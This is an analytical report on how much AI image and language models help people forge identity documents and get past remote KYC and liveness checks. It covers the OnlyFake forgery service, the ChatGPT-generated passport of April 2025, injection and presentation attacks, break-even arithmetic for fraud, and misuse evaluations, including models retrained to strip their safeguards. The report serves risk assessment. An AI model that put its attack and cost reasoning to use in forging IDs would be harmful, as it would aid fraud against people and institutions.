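# How much general-purpose AI models help people forge identity documents and fool liveness checks

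## How remote identity checks work and what uplift means

Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and public agencies use remote identity checks to establish who an applicant is without meeting them. The applicant usually sends a photo of a passport, driver's license or identity card, along with a selfie or a short video of their face. The law requires financial firms to run these checks before opening an account, a duty the industry calls "know your customer" (KYC). The checks work only as long as it is hard to make a convincing picture of an official document or a convincing video of another person's face.

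General-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which are sold for many uses, cast doubt on that assumption. They can produce photographic images from a written request and edit existing ones, and newer agentic versions can carry out sequences of steps on a computer. But forgers had image editors, document templates and paid forgery services before these models existed, so a model's ability to draw a passport doesn't show how much it helps them. Judging that requires knowing which checks a fake has to pass and how the model compares with the older tools.

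### The stages of a check

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an identity check into three steps. The service collects evidence of an identity, confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and then confirms that the person presenting it is its rightful owner. The order of the tests varies between services, but an automated check with no staff present typically runs as follows.

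The applicant photographs the document, normally through the service's app or web page. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number, and checks whether the document has the format and security features of its type. It also compares the printed data with any barcode or machine-readable zone (the coded lines at the foot of a passport page). Temoshok and colleagues also require a test of "document liveness", which looks for evidence that the applicant photographed a physical card rather than a picture of one. They allow an automated system to accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and to reject at most 10% of genuine ones. The 10% figure comes from a test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, a trade-press account. The department tested 12 document systems on several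 kinds of smartphone and advised buyers to pick systems with error rates below 10%.

Next, in the face match, software compares the portrait on the document with the applicant's selfie. The NIST limits are much tighter for this step. The software may confuse two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and may fail to recognize the right person at most once in 100. A face match alone would accept a photograph of the document's owner, so the service adds a liveness check, which tests whether the face on camera belongs to a real person who is present. Passive liveness checks inspect whatever the camera recorded, while active ones ask the applicant to blink or turn their head. Temoshok and colleagues require that fewer than 7% of impersonation attempts succeed.

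The service also compares the applicant's details with other records. It may query the authority that issued the document, or a credit bureau or similar source whose data trace back to an issuing authority. A flawless image of a document that no authority issued can therefore still fail. Under the NIST guideline, the service must also confirm that the person is not recorded as dead. Many fraud checks at this stage rely on information other than images, such as how long a phone account has existed, whether the same device has applied before, and how fast applications are arriving.

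Finally, trained staff may review what the software flagged or conduct the whole session by live video. After a successful check, the service notifies the applicant at a confirmed address or phone number, which gives a victim of impersonation a chance to object.

### Where a fake enters

The path of the evidence can be drawn as a line:

*document and face → camera → app and network → checking software → outside records → human reviewer → decision*

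In a presentation attack, someone shows a fake document or a fake face, such as a printed card or a mask, to a real camera, which records it. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with false images or video before it reaches the checking software. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, makes the same distinction for documents and counts a manipulated file sent through an ordinary upload page as an injection. The term "injection attack" therefore covers anything from uploading a file to interfering with a live video stream, and these differ greatly in difficulty.

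The same AI-made picture can be used in either kind of attack, but the attacker still has to deliver it. Temoshok and colleagues note that when a service demands live capture, an attacker must both get the forged media into the channel and have it pass the liveness tests. They call for technical controls that raise confidence that a genuine sensor produced the images, but concede that live capture and liveness tests do not cover every case. Results from testing a detector on one kind of attack may also not hold for the other. Das and colleagues explain that a detector that looks for the physical traces of printing or of a photographed screen may do well against presented fakes and poorly against injected ones, because an injected image may never have existed as a physical object.

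### How testers count errors

Checking software typically gives each submission a score and accepts or rejects it according to a threshold. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software wrongly accepts, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine submissions that it wrongly rejects. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes APCER as a measure of security and BPCER as a measure of convenience. In document tests, these rates are often called the "document false acceptance rate" and the "document false rejection rate".

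Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester submits 100 attacks and 100 genuine users to the same system at three settings:

| Setting | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 2% | 15% |
| Intermediate | 7 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| Lax | 20 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 20% | 3% |

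The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where APCER and BPCER are equal, here 7%. It gives a single number for comparing systems, but a service has no particular reason to use that setting. Ngan and colleagues instead report APCER with BPCER held at 1%, and BPCER with APCER held at 1%. They recommend the second measure for uses such as access to bank accounts, where a missed attack is expensive.

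Services nonetheless have a strong motive to loosen the threshold, because genuine applicants vastly outnumber attackers. If 100 of 100,000 applicants are attackers, the strict setting in the table lets in 2 attackers and turns away 14,985 honest people, while the lax one lets in 20 attackers and turns away 2,997 honest people. An APCER is nearly meaningless without the matching BPCER, since a system can reach an APCER of 0% by rejecting everyone.

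An APCER for one kind of fake also does not carry over to another. In the test by Ngan and colleagues, with BPCER held at 1%, the best software missed none of the photographs shown to the camera but 13% of attacks of another, undisclosed type. For documents, the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, uses "species" in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) to mean a class of fakes made by a common production method. AI-generated images would be one such species, and a test that includes none of them cannot measure how often they are accepted.

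A 2025 government test of seven document-checking systems illustrates both problems. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones. The fraudulent documents came through a DHS investigations laboratory, and it is unclear from the article whether an AI model made any of them.

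### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve, or how much more cheaply, with a model than with the best tools they would otherwise use. It is a difference:

*uplift = result with the model − result at the baseline*

The baseline is what the same person could do without the model, for example with image-editing software or by paying a forgery service. Most disagreements about uplift are about this baseline. If a novice would get 4 in 100 fake documents accepted with a model's help, but 0 unaided, 3 with an image editor and 10 by buying from a forger, then the model adds 4 percentage points over working unaided, 1 over the image editor and nothing over the forger. The paid service is easy to forget because the buyer needs no skill. The sellers do not necessarily depend on AI either. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) finds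 that underground suppliers appear to work mainly from templates and conventional image editing, with generative AI in a minor role.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses of the term "uplift". The research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute means help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next. OpenAI's usage is of little help for forgery, because a new image model may draw documents far better than its predecessor and still offer nothing to someone who already owns a good template.

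*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) built the same idea into a method for assessing the risk of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It defined marginal risk as the additional risk to society compared with closed models or with earlier technology, such as web search. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without the model. Next, the analyst presents evidence that the model adds to that risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

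To apply the method to identity fraud, an analyst would first specify the attacker, such as a lone novice who wants to open one bank account or a group that wants to open thousands. The analyst would establish what fake documents already cost and how often they pass, count record checks and device checks among the existing defenses, and consider whether firms could respond cheaply, for instance by reading a passport's chip instead of photographing its data page. The answer could easily differ between the two attackers, because a group with its own templates and practiced staff may gain only speed from AI.

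Kapoor and colleagues applied their scheme to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They did not mean that the six studies were wrong, only that the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. Using evidence available in early 2024, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, which the models let non-experts produce with less effort than before. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still described most evaluations as lacking a systematic comparison with existing tools.

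### Five things a study can measure

Research on AI and forged identity evidence uses at least five different outcomes, and headlines often report one as though it were another.

1. Compliance: whether the model does what the user asks or refuses. Refusals are easy to count, but a refused request does not show what a persistent user could obtain, and a granted one may yield something useless.
2. Appearance: how good the image looks, to ordinary viewers or to forensic examiners. People and software attend to different things, so an image that fools one may not fool the other.
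3. Acceptance: whether a checking system passes the fake. This is what APCER expresses, for one system, one setting and one kind of attack.
4. Cost: how much money, time and skill an attempt takes, or an accepted attempt.
5. Fraud: whether crime in the world goes up. Fraudsters hide their work, and incident reports seldom identify the model involved, so a rise in the totals is hard to attribute to any one tool.

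Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the next. A model that never refuses might make images that no system accepts. A cheap fake that passes might only replace one the criminal would have bought elsewhere, leaving total fraud unchanged. Uplift can be calculated for any of the five measures if there is a baseline, but it matters most for acceptance, cost and fraud.

### Cost per accepted submission

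Price and quality pull in opposite directions when a cheap fake fails more often than an expensive one. A simple formula puts them on one scale. If every attempt has the same chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker needs on average one divided by that chance attempts to succeed once. Hence:

*expected cost per accepted submission = cost per attempt ÷ chance of acceptance*

The following numbers are invented, although $15 is close to what OnlyFake, a paid service for fake document images, charged. A $15 image that a service accepts 10% of the time costs $15 ÷ 0.10 = $150 per acceptance. A $1 image accepted 0.5% of the time costs $1 ÷ 0.005 = $200 per acceptance, a third more. The $1 image would break even at an acceptance rate of about 0.67%, so a small improvement in quality could make it the cheaper option. A test too small to distinguish 0.5% from 0.7% could not show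 which image costs less per acceptance.

The formula leaves out a lot, and most of what it omits makes the cheap image less useful to an attacker. It assumes the attacker can keep trying. At a 0.5% acceptance rate, one acceptance takes 200 attempts on average, and a service that recognizes devices or monitors how quickly applications arrive will probably intervene long before that. If the service stops an attacker after five attempts, the $15 image still has a 41% chance of being accepted at least once, compared with about 2.5% for the $1 image.

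If each attempt also costs an invented $10 in labor and other expenses beyond the image, the figures become $250 and $2,200. An image model most visibly lowers the price of the image, but that price then hardly matters compared with the acceptance rate.

Each later check reduces the share of fakes that succeed. If 10% of fakes pass the document test, 5% of those pass the face match and liveness check, and half of the rest pass the comparison with records, one submission in 400 passes every check. At $15 per image, each opened account then costs $6,000. Many tests report only the acceptance rate for the document stage, which would understate that cost by a factor of 40. The formula, a ratio of dollars to probability, also leaves out skill. It does not capture the change for someone who goes from being unable to make a usable fake at any price to being able to make one.

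### The trial that would measure uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift would be a randomized trial with people who have no experience of forgery. Half would get a web browser and ordinary image-editing software, and the other half would get the same tools plus a general-purpose model. Both groups would try to produce evidence for fictitious identities. The researchers would submit the results to a realistic checking system, isolated from any real service and run at its operator's normal setting. They would also put genuine users through the system to measure its BPCER. They would record acceptance at each stage, along with the hours and money spent. They would then compare the results with bought forgeries, which novices with money can already get without a model.

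Researchers in other fields have already worked out much of how to design uplift studies. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the control participants an ordinary search engine, and has one group work without the model on the first day and with it on the second. This distinguishes help with producing a new plan from help with improving an existing one, which would also be informative for forged documents. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for defining uplift from an explicit threat model and measuring success at several stages, not only at the end.

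Such a trial would be hard to run well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that control participants may use AI anyway and that models may change during the study. The first problem is especially serious here because common image editors now include generative functions, which also makes a baseline without AI increasingly artificial. If successes are rare, the trial would also need a large sample. Suppose the true acceptance rates were 2% without the model and 5% with it. At the significance threshold of 0.005 that the same guidelines propose for new causal claims, a study would need roughly 1,000 independent submissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

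A limited search of preprints and the open web up to December 2026 found no published trial of this kind for identity fraud, though companies may hold unpublished results. Existing studies cover parts of such a trial. The DHS tests used working document-checking systems but did not compare forgers with and without a model. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* tests image generators directly but evaluates their output through manual forensic examination instead of a checking system.

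The closest published study is from the UK's AI Security Institute. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Law-enforcement and policy experts helped design the scenarios, which each used twelve requests to follow a fraud from planning to expansion. Another language model graded the 20,088 resulting evaluations on two six-point scales, one for whether the material was ready to use and one for whether it went beyond what a web search would provide.

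On the first scale, 88.5% of responses scored one or two, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 67.5% did so on the second. Ready-to-use material or better appeared in 5.6% of responses, but the share rose to 22.5% for models retrained to remove their safeguards. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models provided relatively little uplift unless users made serious efforts to get around the safeguards.

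This evidence concerns whether the models complied and how useful their answers appeared. No participants attempted a fraud or ran the output through a checking system, and experts estimated what a web search would have yielded instead of running one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The most important limitation is that the study covered only text. In its summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute notes that images, audio and video may offer different levels of uplift, which it did not measure. Mai and colleagues specifically mention document forgery as a case where results could differ, and cite UK figures that attribute 30% of false applications for bank accounts to it.

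## OnlyFake, a paid service for fake document images

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of fake passports, driver's licenses and other identity documents for about $15 each. It opened around 2021, years before a general-purpose chatbot could draw a plausible passport. Its operator has pleaded guilty in a US court and spoken to a journalist, so more is known about its prices and methods than about those of most forgery sellers. OnlyFake is therefore a useful baseline for what someone with a little money and no skill could already buy.

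### The court case

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release of February 26, 2026, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, Yurii Nazarenko, a 27-year-old Ukrainian, operated the site. From about 2021 into 2024, it received at least "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in cryptocurrency, and customers used it to generate at least about 10,000 images. They could order driver's licenses for all fifty US states, US passports and Social Security cards, and passports from about 56 other countries. The images could look like flat scans or photographs of a document lying on a table. The site sold discounted packages of up to 1,000 images.

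Undercover FBI agents bought five documents from OnlyFake in May and June 2024 and received all five as advertised, according to *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a summary of the indictment on the fraud blog Frank on Fraud. The purchases don't show whether a bank would have accepted the documents.

Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025. In February 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. When the judge sentenced him in June 2026, she considered the year he had already spent in custody sufficient punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Prosecutors dropped the other six counts and the court ordered his removal to Ukraine, according to РИА Новости's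 *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a Russian state news agency report based on court papers. Immigration authorities then held him for another two months and deported him in August, according to Antipov's *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (2026), a Russian trade-press summary of an interview Nazarenko gave later.

### The test at an exchange

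The site became widely known in February 2024 through *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*, an investigation by the technology news outlet 404 Media. The reporter generated an image of a California driver's license that appeared to lie on a carpet, with a name, address and signature of his choosing. He then used a second image to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Frank on Fraud, that image was of a British passport and passed on the first try.

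Passing a working company's check is better evidence than a judgment that the picture looked real, but this is a single result. 404 Media said in a follow-up that it had made two images and used one. A single attempt would succeed one time in 20 even if OKX accepted only 5% of such images, so the test is compatible with almost any acceptance rate. Journalists are also more likely to publish a success than a failure. And nobody can tell whether the image was unusually good or the check unusually lax without knowing how many genuine customers OKX was turning away at the time. According to Antipov, former OKX employees said that the exchange tightened its checks after the experiment, in which case the result may not describe later conditions.

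Other evidence suggests that OKX was not an isolated case, though none of it shows how often the fakes succeed. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the site owner's claim that his images would also work at several other large exchanges. This claim was separate from 404 Media's one test. In March 2024, Biometric Update quoted a researcher at Au10tix, an identity-verification company, who said that "the hype is bigger than the quality" of the documents. His team was still surprised that the fakes had defeated various automated checking systems. Au10tix sells a competing check, so it had some interest in saying that these systems had failed.

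There are also signs that people used the fakes. In August 2024 an article published by GARP, an association of risk managers, reported that one client of a fraud-detection business had received 68 OnlyFake submissions in one weekend. That figure includes only the fakes that were detected, and the article doesn't give the total number of applications. Antipov also describes a letter that United Nations experts sent Nazarenko in February 2024, which said that North Korean IT workers had used his documents to register on freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment services under false names. If so, the images worked repeatedly, but a freelance marketplace's checks may be much weaker than a bank's.

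All of this concerns images of documents. The owner told 404 Media that he planned to add a selfie generator, which suggests that in early 2024 customers still needed another way to get past any face match or liveness check. The $15 therefore bought only part of the evidence needed for a full remote check.

### How much of the work AI did

The site advertised itself as an AI product. 404 Media quoted its claims that it used "neural networks" and "generators" that could produce up to 20,000 documents a day, and that the era of forging documents in Photoshop was ending. These were the seller's own claims, made when AI was an attractive label. The reporter confirmed that images arrived almost instantly, but a program that fills in a template can be just as fast.

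Some press accounts attribute the same description to the authorities. *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* (Underhill, 2026) reports that prosecutors said AI made the operation automatic and scalable, and РИА Новости reports that US investigators said the site used AI. The Justice Department's press release summarizes the charging documents and explains what customers could order, but it does not mention AI. The guilty plea does not settle whether the site used AI either, because the offense Nazarenko admitted does not depend on which software made the images.

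The opposing view is that OnlyFake was mainly an automated way of filling in templates. *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud*, an analysis by Resistant AI, which sells document-fraud detection, cites the site's own FAQ. There, OnlyFake said customers could not download the finished Photoshop file because they could then steal its templates. This is fairly direct evidence that each image was built on a stored template. *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025), a history of the site from the same company, describes a template seller that became a document generator. Resistant AI has a commercial reason to emphasize templates, since it markets its ability to spot documents made from shared ones, but the FAQ answer came from OnlyFake.

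In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (December 2025), Alexander Vinogradov calls it a "plausible hypothesis" that OnlyFake built its images on templates and used AI only for tasks such as making portraits and signatures or blending in backgrounds. He bases this on publicly available samples and a comparison with similar services. His most concrete finding is about a different seller, whose images reused a fixed set of templates and a few backgrounds and carried metadata from standard editing software. This shows that a forgery business could operate without generative AI, but it is only indirect evidence about OnlyFake.

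Nazarenko's own account appeared eleven months later in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026). He said he began by editing passports by hand in Photoshop, spending up to a week on a single high-quality document. He then made templates, which sped up the work, and built a website that filled them in automatically with a customer's details. He added generative AI only after it became mainstream. According to Antipov's summary, Nazarenko used AI to generate faces and backgrounds that made the pictures look more real, and made the templates from high-quality scans of identity documents that he had paid for.

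This account is one man's recollection of his own crime, and no outsider has published an inspection of the site's code. However, it matches what Vinogradov had inferred from the outside. It contradicts the site's earlier advertising, but the site had every reason to play up AI to customers. The template account is therefore better supported. The "AI-driven" label may still be partly true, since AI may have made parts of many of the images.

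The order of events matters more than the label for measuring uplift. Templates and ordinary automation accounted for most of the labor saved when the time per document fell from a week to a few minutes. AI's contribution would be any increase in the chance of acceptance due to the generated faces and backgrounds. That increase could be considerable, because many services ask for a photograph of a physical card and not a scan. Estimating it would require acceptance rates for the site's images before and after the change, and the public evidence contains neither. Antipov's summary also does not identify the AI models involved, so the case provides little evidence about general-purpose models in particular.

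### Checking the $15 price

The court figures allow a rough check of the reported price. The Justice Department says the site received at least "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and that Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of its activity. The Washington Times (2026) reported the $1.2 million as revenue. Dividing each sum by 10,000 images gives an average price, and dividing it by $15 gives the number of images the site would have had to sell at that price. The table uses $200,000 as the lowest amount that "hundreds of thousands" could mean.

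| Revenue assumed | Average price if 10,000 images sold | Images sold if each cost $15 |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $20 | about 13,300 |
| $1.2 million | $120 | 80,000 |

At $15 each, 10,000 images would have brought in only $150,000, which doesn't match either row. The most likely explanation is that the site sold far more than 10,000 images. The department wrote "at least approximately", and prosecutors need to count only what they can prove. Bulk discounts would lower the average price below $15, making the implied number of images even higher.

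Other explanations are possible. Some of the money may have come from other products, such as the templates that Indra says the site sold earlier. The dollar value of cryptocurrency also swung widely between 2021 and 2024, so the total depends on the dates used to convert it. Both sides agreed to the forfeiture figure in the plea agreement, and it may differ from audited sales. The calculation therefore can't confirm the $15 price. 404 Media's report of the price, based on using the site, is better evidence. The $15 is best read as the list price of a single image in early 2024.

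Even 80,000 images over three years would average only about 73 a day, far below the claimed 20,000 documents a day. Something other than the software's capacity appears to have limited the site's sales, perhaps demand or how many buyers could find it.

### What forgers could already buy

OnlyFake was one seller among many. *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025), a blog post by the identity-verification company Entrust, says that document templates had been easy to find online for years and that fraudsters used them with Photoshop. Resistant AI (2022) counted more than 150 template sellers offering over 200,000 templates, at average prices of $17 for utility bills and $18 for bank documents. Those are a vendor's counts, and the prices do not cover identity documents.

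In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses*, prosecutors allege that a seller in Bangladesh charged $12 for a US passport template, $14.05 for a Montana driver's license and $9.37 for a Social Security card. He allegedly took in more than $2.9 million from over 1,400 customers in four years, or about $2,000 each. At roughly $12 an item, the average customer would have bought around 170 templates, so many of the buyers may have been resellers or people running fraud at scale. The department's announcement does not mention AI. In another case, the department linked about $6.4 million to a marketplace that sold counterfeit documents for as little as $9. The FBI had been investigating that marketplace since August 2022.

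These prices are for different products. A template is an editable file that the buyer must still fill in convincingly, while OnlyFake delivered a finished picture. For a novice, the finished picture is the relevant alternative to a chatbot, though a practiced forger might compare the chatbot with the cheaper template plus the time needed to fill it in.

A general-purpose model that produced an equally good image for free would save an OnlyFake customer at most $15 per attempt. If its images failed more often, the customer could easily end up paying more per accepted submission. A study that compares a chatbot user with someone who has no tools at all would attribute to the chatbot a capability that people have been able to buy since about 2021.

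A model could still make forgery easier in ways that OnlyFake's price does not reflect. OnlyFake's customers had to find an underground site, pay in cryptocurrency and trust an anonymous criminal to deliver. For a time, some of the site's buyers were FBI agents. A chatbot removes those obstacles, which may matter most to people who would never have approached a forger. However, the company that runs the chatbot may refuse the request or keep a record of it.

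As a baseline for AI models, OnlyFake's quality is much less certain than its price. One of its images passed the check at OKX, but nobody has published an acceptance rate for its documents to compare with a model's. Comparing a new model's results with that success from early 2024 would not be enough, because exchanges have had time to change their checks.

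## The ChatGPT passport of April 2025

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, as part of its GPT-4o model. Users were soon sharing realistic pictures of flight cancellations, bank transfers, university degrees and medical prescriptions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*. On April 1, Borys Musielak, a Polish engineer and founding partner of the venture capital firm SMOK Ventures, posted an image of a passport on X. He wrote that he had made the replica of his own passport with GPT-4o in five minutes, and that "most automated KYC systems would likely accept" it. News outlets later reported that the image had passed real identity checks, but Musielak had never submitted it to one.

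In his post, Musielak declared any check that treats images as proof obsolete and said the same of selfies and video, although his five-minute experiment involved only a passport. *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport* (Paganini, 2025) reproduced the post almost in full.

Using his own passport avoided harming anyone else, but it made the task easier than actual fraud. If the replica kept his details, they would match official records, and the portrait would match his selfie. A fraudster with an invented identity would fail a check against those records, and one with a stolen identity would still have to get past the face match.

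Musielak also had money at stake. His post recommended digital identity wallets of the kind the European Union requires, and named Authologic, a company his fund had invested in, as a supplier. Biometric Update's *Polish startup raises $8.2M to combat AI-driven fraud with digital ID* lists SMOK among the investors in a funding round for which Authologic presented itself as a defense against AI-driven fraud. The company told Maddyness in an interview, *What was the catalyst for launching Authologic?* (2025), that it had started specifically to replace photo-based KYC. Musielak disclosed the investment in the post, and it doesn't make him wrong, but his prediction that photo checks are finished deserves more caution because he has invested in their replacement.

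### How an opinion became a test result

Musielak had written that most systems would "likely" accept the image. Within days, some articles reported this prediction as something that had happened. The Times of India reported that the passport had "bypassed basic KYC checks" used by companies such as Revolut, a digital bank, and Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. In his April 6 headline, Paganini described the replica as "bypassing KYC". His article quoted Musielak's hedged sentence, but then repeated the claim about Revolut and Binance and attributed it to "Tech News".

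The financial commentator Chris Skinner made the same leap in a blog post, The Finanser's *I can create a fake Chris in minutes thanks to AI* (2025). He quoted Musielak, then a few lines later stated as fact that the passport had got through checks at major banks and fintech platforms. Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards* was more careful, reporting only that Musielak claimed the document could pass most automated checks.

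The false version was still circulating a year later. In *AI-Generated Fake IDs*, a company blog post about defenses against forged documents, Carter (2026) wrote that the passport had passed automated checks at platforms like Revolut and Binance. Carter also called Musielak a security researcher, which made the supposed test sound like professional work.

The correction came several months after the post, when the story had begun to spread on social media again. In *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs*, an article for the financial-surveillance news site The Rage, L33tz traced the claim to the Times of India and asked Musielak about it. Musielak replied, "They made it up". He said he had never tested the passport against any KYC system and was sure it would not pass "any proper KYC", but that a professional could produce something much better and "maybe passable". L33tz could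 not reach the Times of India for comment.

L33tz is critical of digital identity schemes and argues that such scares help to promote them, so the article is not neutral either. Musielak's denial is still strong evidence. He was the person best placed to know whether a test had happened, and the denial went against his interest, because the false story made Authologic's product look more necessary.

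His two statements are hard to reconcile. In April he expected most automated systems to accept the image, but months later he was certain that no proper one would. Both could be true if most automated systems are not "proper" ones, but he gave no evidence for that. Neither statement is based on a measurement, so the later one is no better an estimate of how often these systems would accept the image.

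### What the picture established

Research on forged identity evidence measures five outcomes: compliance, appearance, acceptance, cost and fraud. Musielak's post partly established only the first two. It showed that GPT-4o had complied at least once with a request for a passport image, but not how often it would do so, because Musielak published no count of refusals or failed attempts. The post also showed that the result could look convincing to people scrolling through a social network, though they saw only one image, which Musielak had chosen to post.

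An engineer took five minutes to make one image, but that figure doesn't show how many images a user would need to make before a service accepted one. At five minutes each, making enough images could take 50 minutes if the service accepted 10% of them, or almost 17 hours if it accepted 0.5%.

OnlyFake already produced forgeries faster than ChatGPT for anyone who could pay. The main change was that an ordinary user could try forging a passport with a mainstream product.

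Cheap fakes could matter even if they are no better than older ones. The Decoder suggested that the volume of forgeries could overwhelm organizations that check documents only briefly, for example for small compensation claims or job applications. Even if detection rates stayed the same, more fakes would get through. A system that catches 99% of forgeries misses 10 out of 1,000 and 100 out of 10,000. This argument assumes that people will submit the additional forgeries, which a viral picture can't show.

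The researchers and security vendors interviewed for Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) had not seen any clear examples of fraudsters using images from the new generator. But the article appeared on April 3, two days after Musielak's post, which was far too early for the lack of examples to be reassuring.

### Whether OpenAI changed anything

Paganini wrote that ChatGPT began rejecting similar requests within hours of the demonstration. Biometric Update also described a swift response and said OpenAI "may have" introduced labels, because some newer document images carried words such as "sample" or "not for official use". Neither article cited a statement from OpenAI or a systematic test.

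Some refusals were already in place at about the time of the post. An Axios reporter tried the generator on the same day, April 1, and it refused to make a replica of a New Jersey driver's license. It offered a generic identity card instead, which the reporter found unconvincing. The reporter easily obtained a fake receipt and a document showing that someone had a job at Apple. The article doesn't give the hour of the test, so the generator could have been changed very soon after Musielak's post. Even so, a refusal seen later that week is poor evidence of a new policy. Models may also treat a passport differently from a license, or answer the same request differently on two occasions. To detect a change, testers would need to repeat the same set of requests many times before and after the supposed date.

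OpenAI's statements from the period were general. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible", monitored the images they made and acted on violations of its policies. The company also said it would keep refining those policies. In a statement about fake receipts, quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*, OpenAI said that all its images carried C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of an image's origin. The metadata helps only if the recipient checks it, which The Decoder noted required a specific verification tool.

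A year later, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) that it had used safety filters for text and images since the GPT-4o launch and had improved them continuously. It did not link any improvement to the passport or report separate results for identity documents. It is plausible that OpenAI tightened its filters in response to Musielak, but there is no sound public source for this.

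### Entrust's reply

In June 2025 the identity-verification company Entrust published a rebuttal to the idea that ChatGPT had made remote checks useless. In it, Olivier Koch, who leads an AI team there, wrote that the new image generator was overwhelmingly not "the fraud apocalypse". He noted that digital forgeries had existed for years and gave several reasons why a realistic picture might fail the checks.

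Koch wrote that software can notice what people miss, because AI-made documents and faces leave traces that a detector can recognize after training on millions of samples. He conceded that such images could fool "even the trained human eye", though the caption under Entrust's own ChatGPT-made examples mentions only an untrained eye. If he is right about the detectors, the reaction on social media is a poor guide to whether an automated check would accept a fake, because viewers were judging how real it looked to a person, which matters least to such a check.

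Koch also stressed that a fraudster needs an injection attack to submit an AI-made image to a service that requires live photos, and the service can look for signs of such an attack on the device. Musielak's post did not address this step. Koch's argument is much weaker for services that accept uploaded files.

Fraudsters normally test a method on a small scale, adjust it after each rejection and expand once it works. Koch argued that highly realistic fakes make this harder, because someone whose near-perfect image is rejected has little idea what to change. He also argued that repeated submissions can give a fraudster away, since a provider can notice variations of the same document or face. The second argument is more convincing, because a fake that rarely passes needs many attempts, whatever its maker learns from each rejection.

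Entrust showed documents it had made with ChatGPT but published no test results. It didn't report what share of the fakes its detectors caught, or what share of genuine customers they rejected at the same setting. It also had a reason to be reassuring, since it sells the kind of check that Musielak had pronounced dead. The post promoted Entrust's face-verification product and described the company's decade of accumulated data as a "unique edge" against deepfakes. Even if Entrust's software works as well as Koch suggested, its competitors' software may not.

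Koch expected AI-generated government IDs to become more common because they are cheap and easy to produce in bulk. In his example, if a bitcoin company offers $50 for opening an account, 1,000 fake accounts would earn $50,000 in a few hours.

That sum leaves out failed attempts and the cost of making them. With a $15 image and no other expenses, a fraudster would need an acceptance rate of 30% to break even on a $50 reward. If each attempt also took a hypothetical $10 in labor, the break-even rate would be 50% with the bought image and 20% with a free one. Free images could therefore make some low-value fraud newly profitable, if services accept them about as often as paid ones. Neither Musielak nor Entrust published the acceptance rates needed to check this.

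### Indian identity cards and Nano Banana

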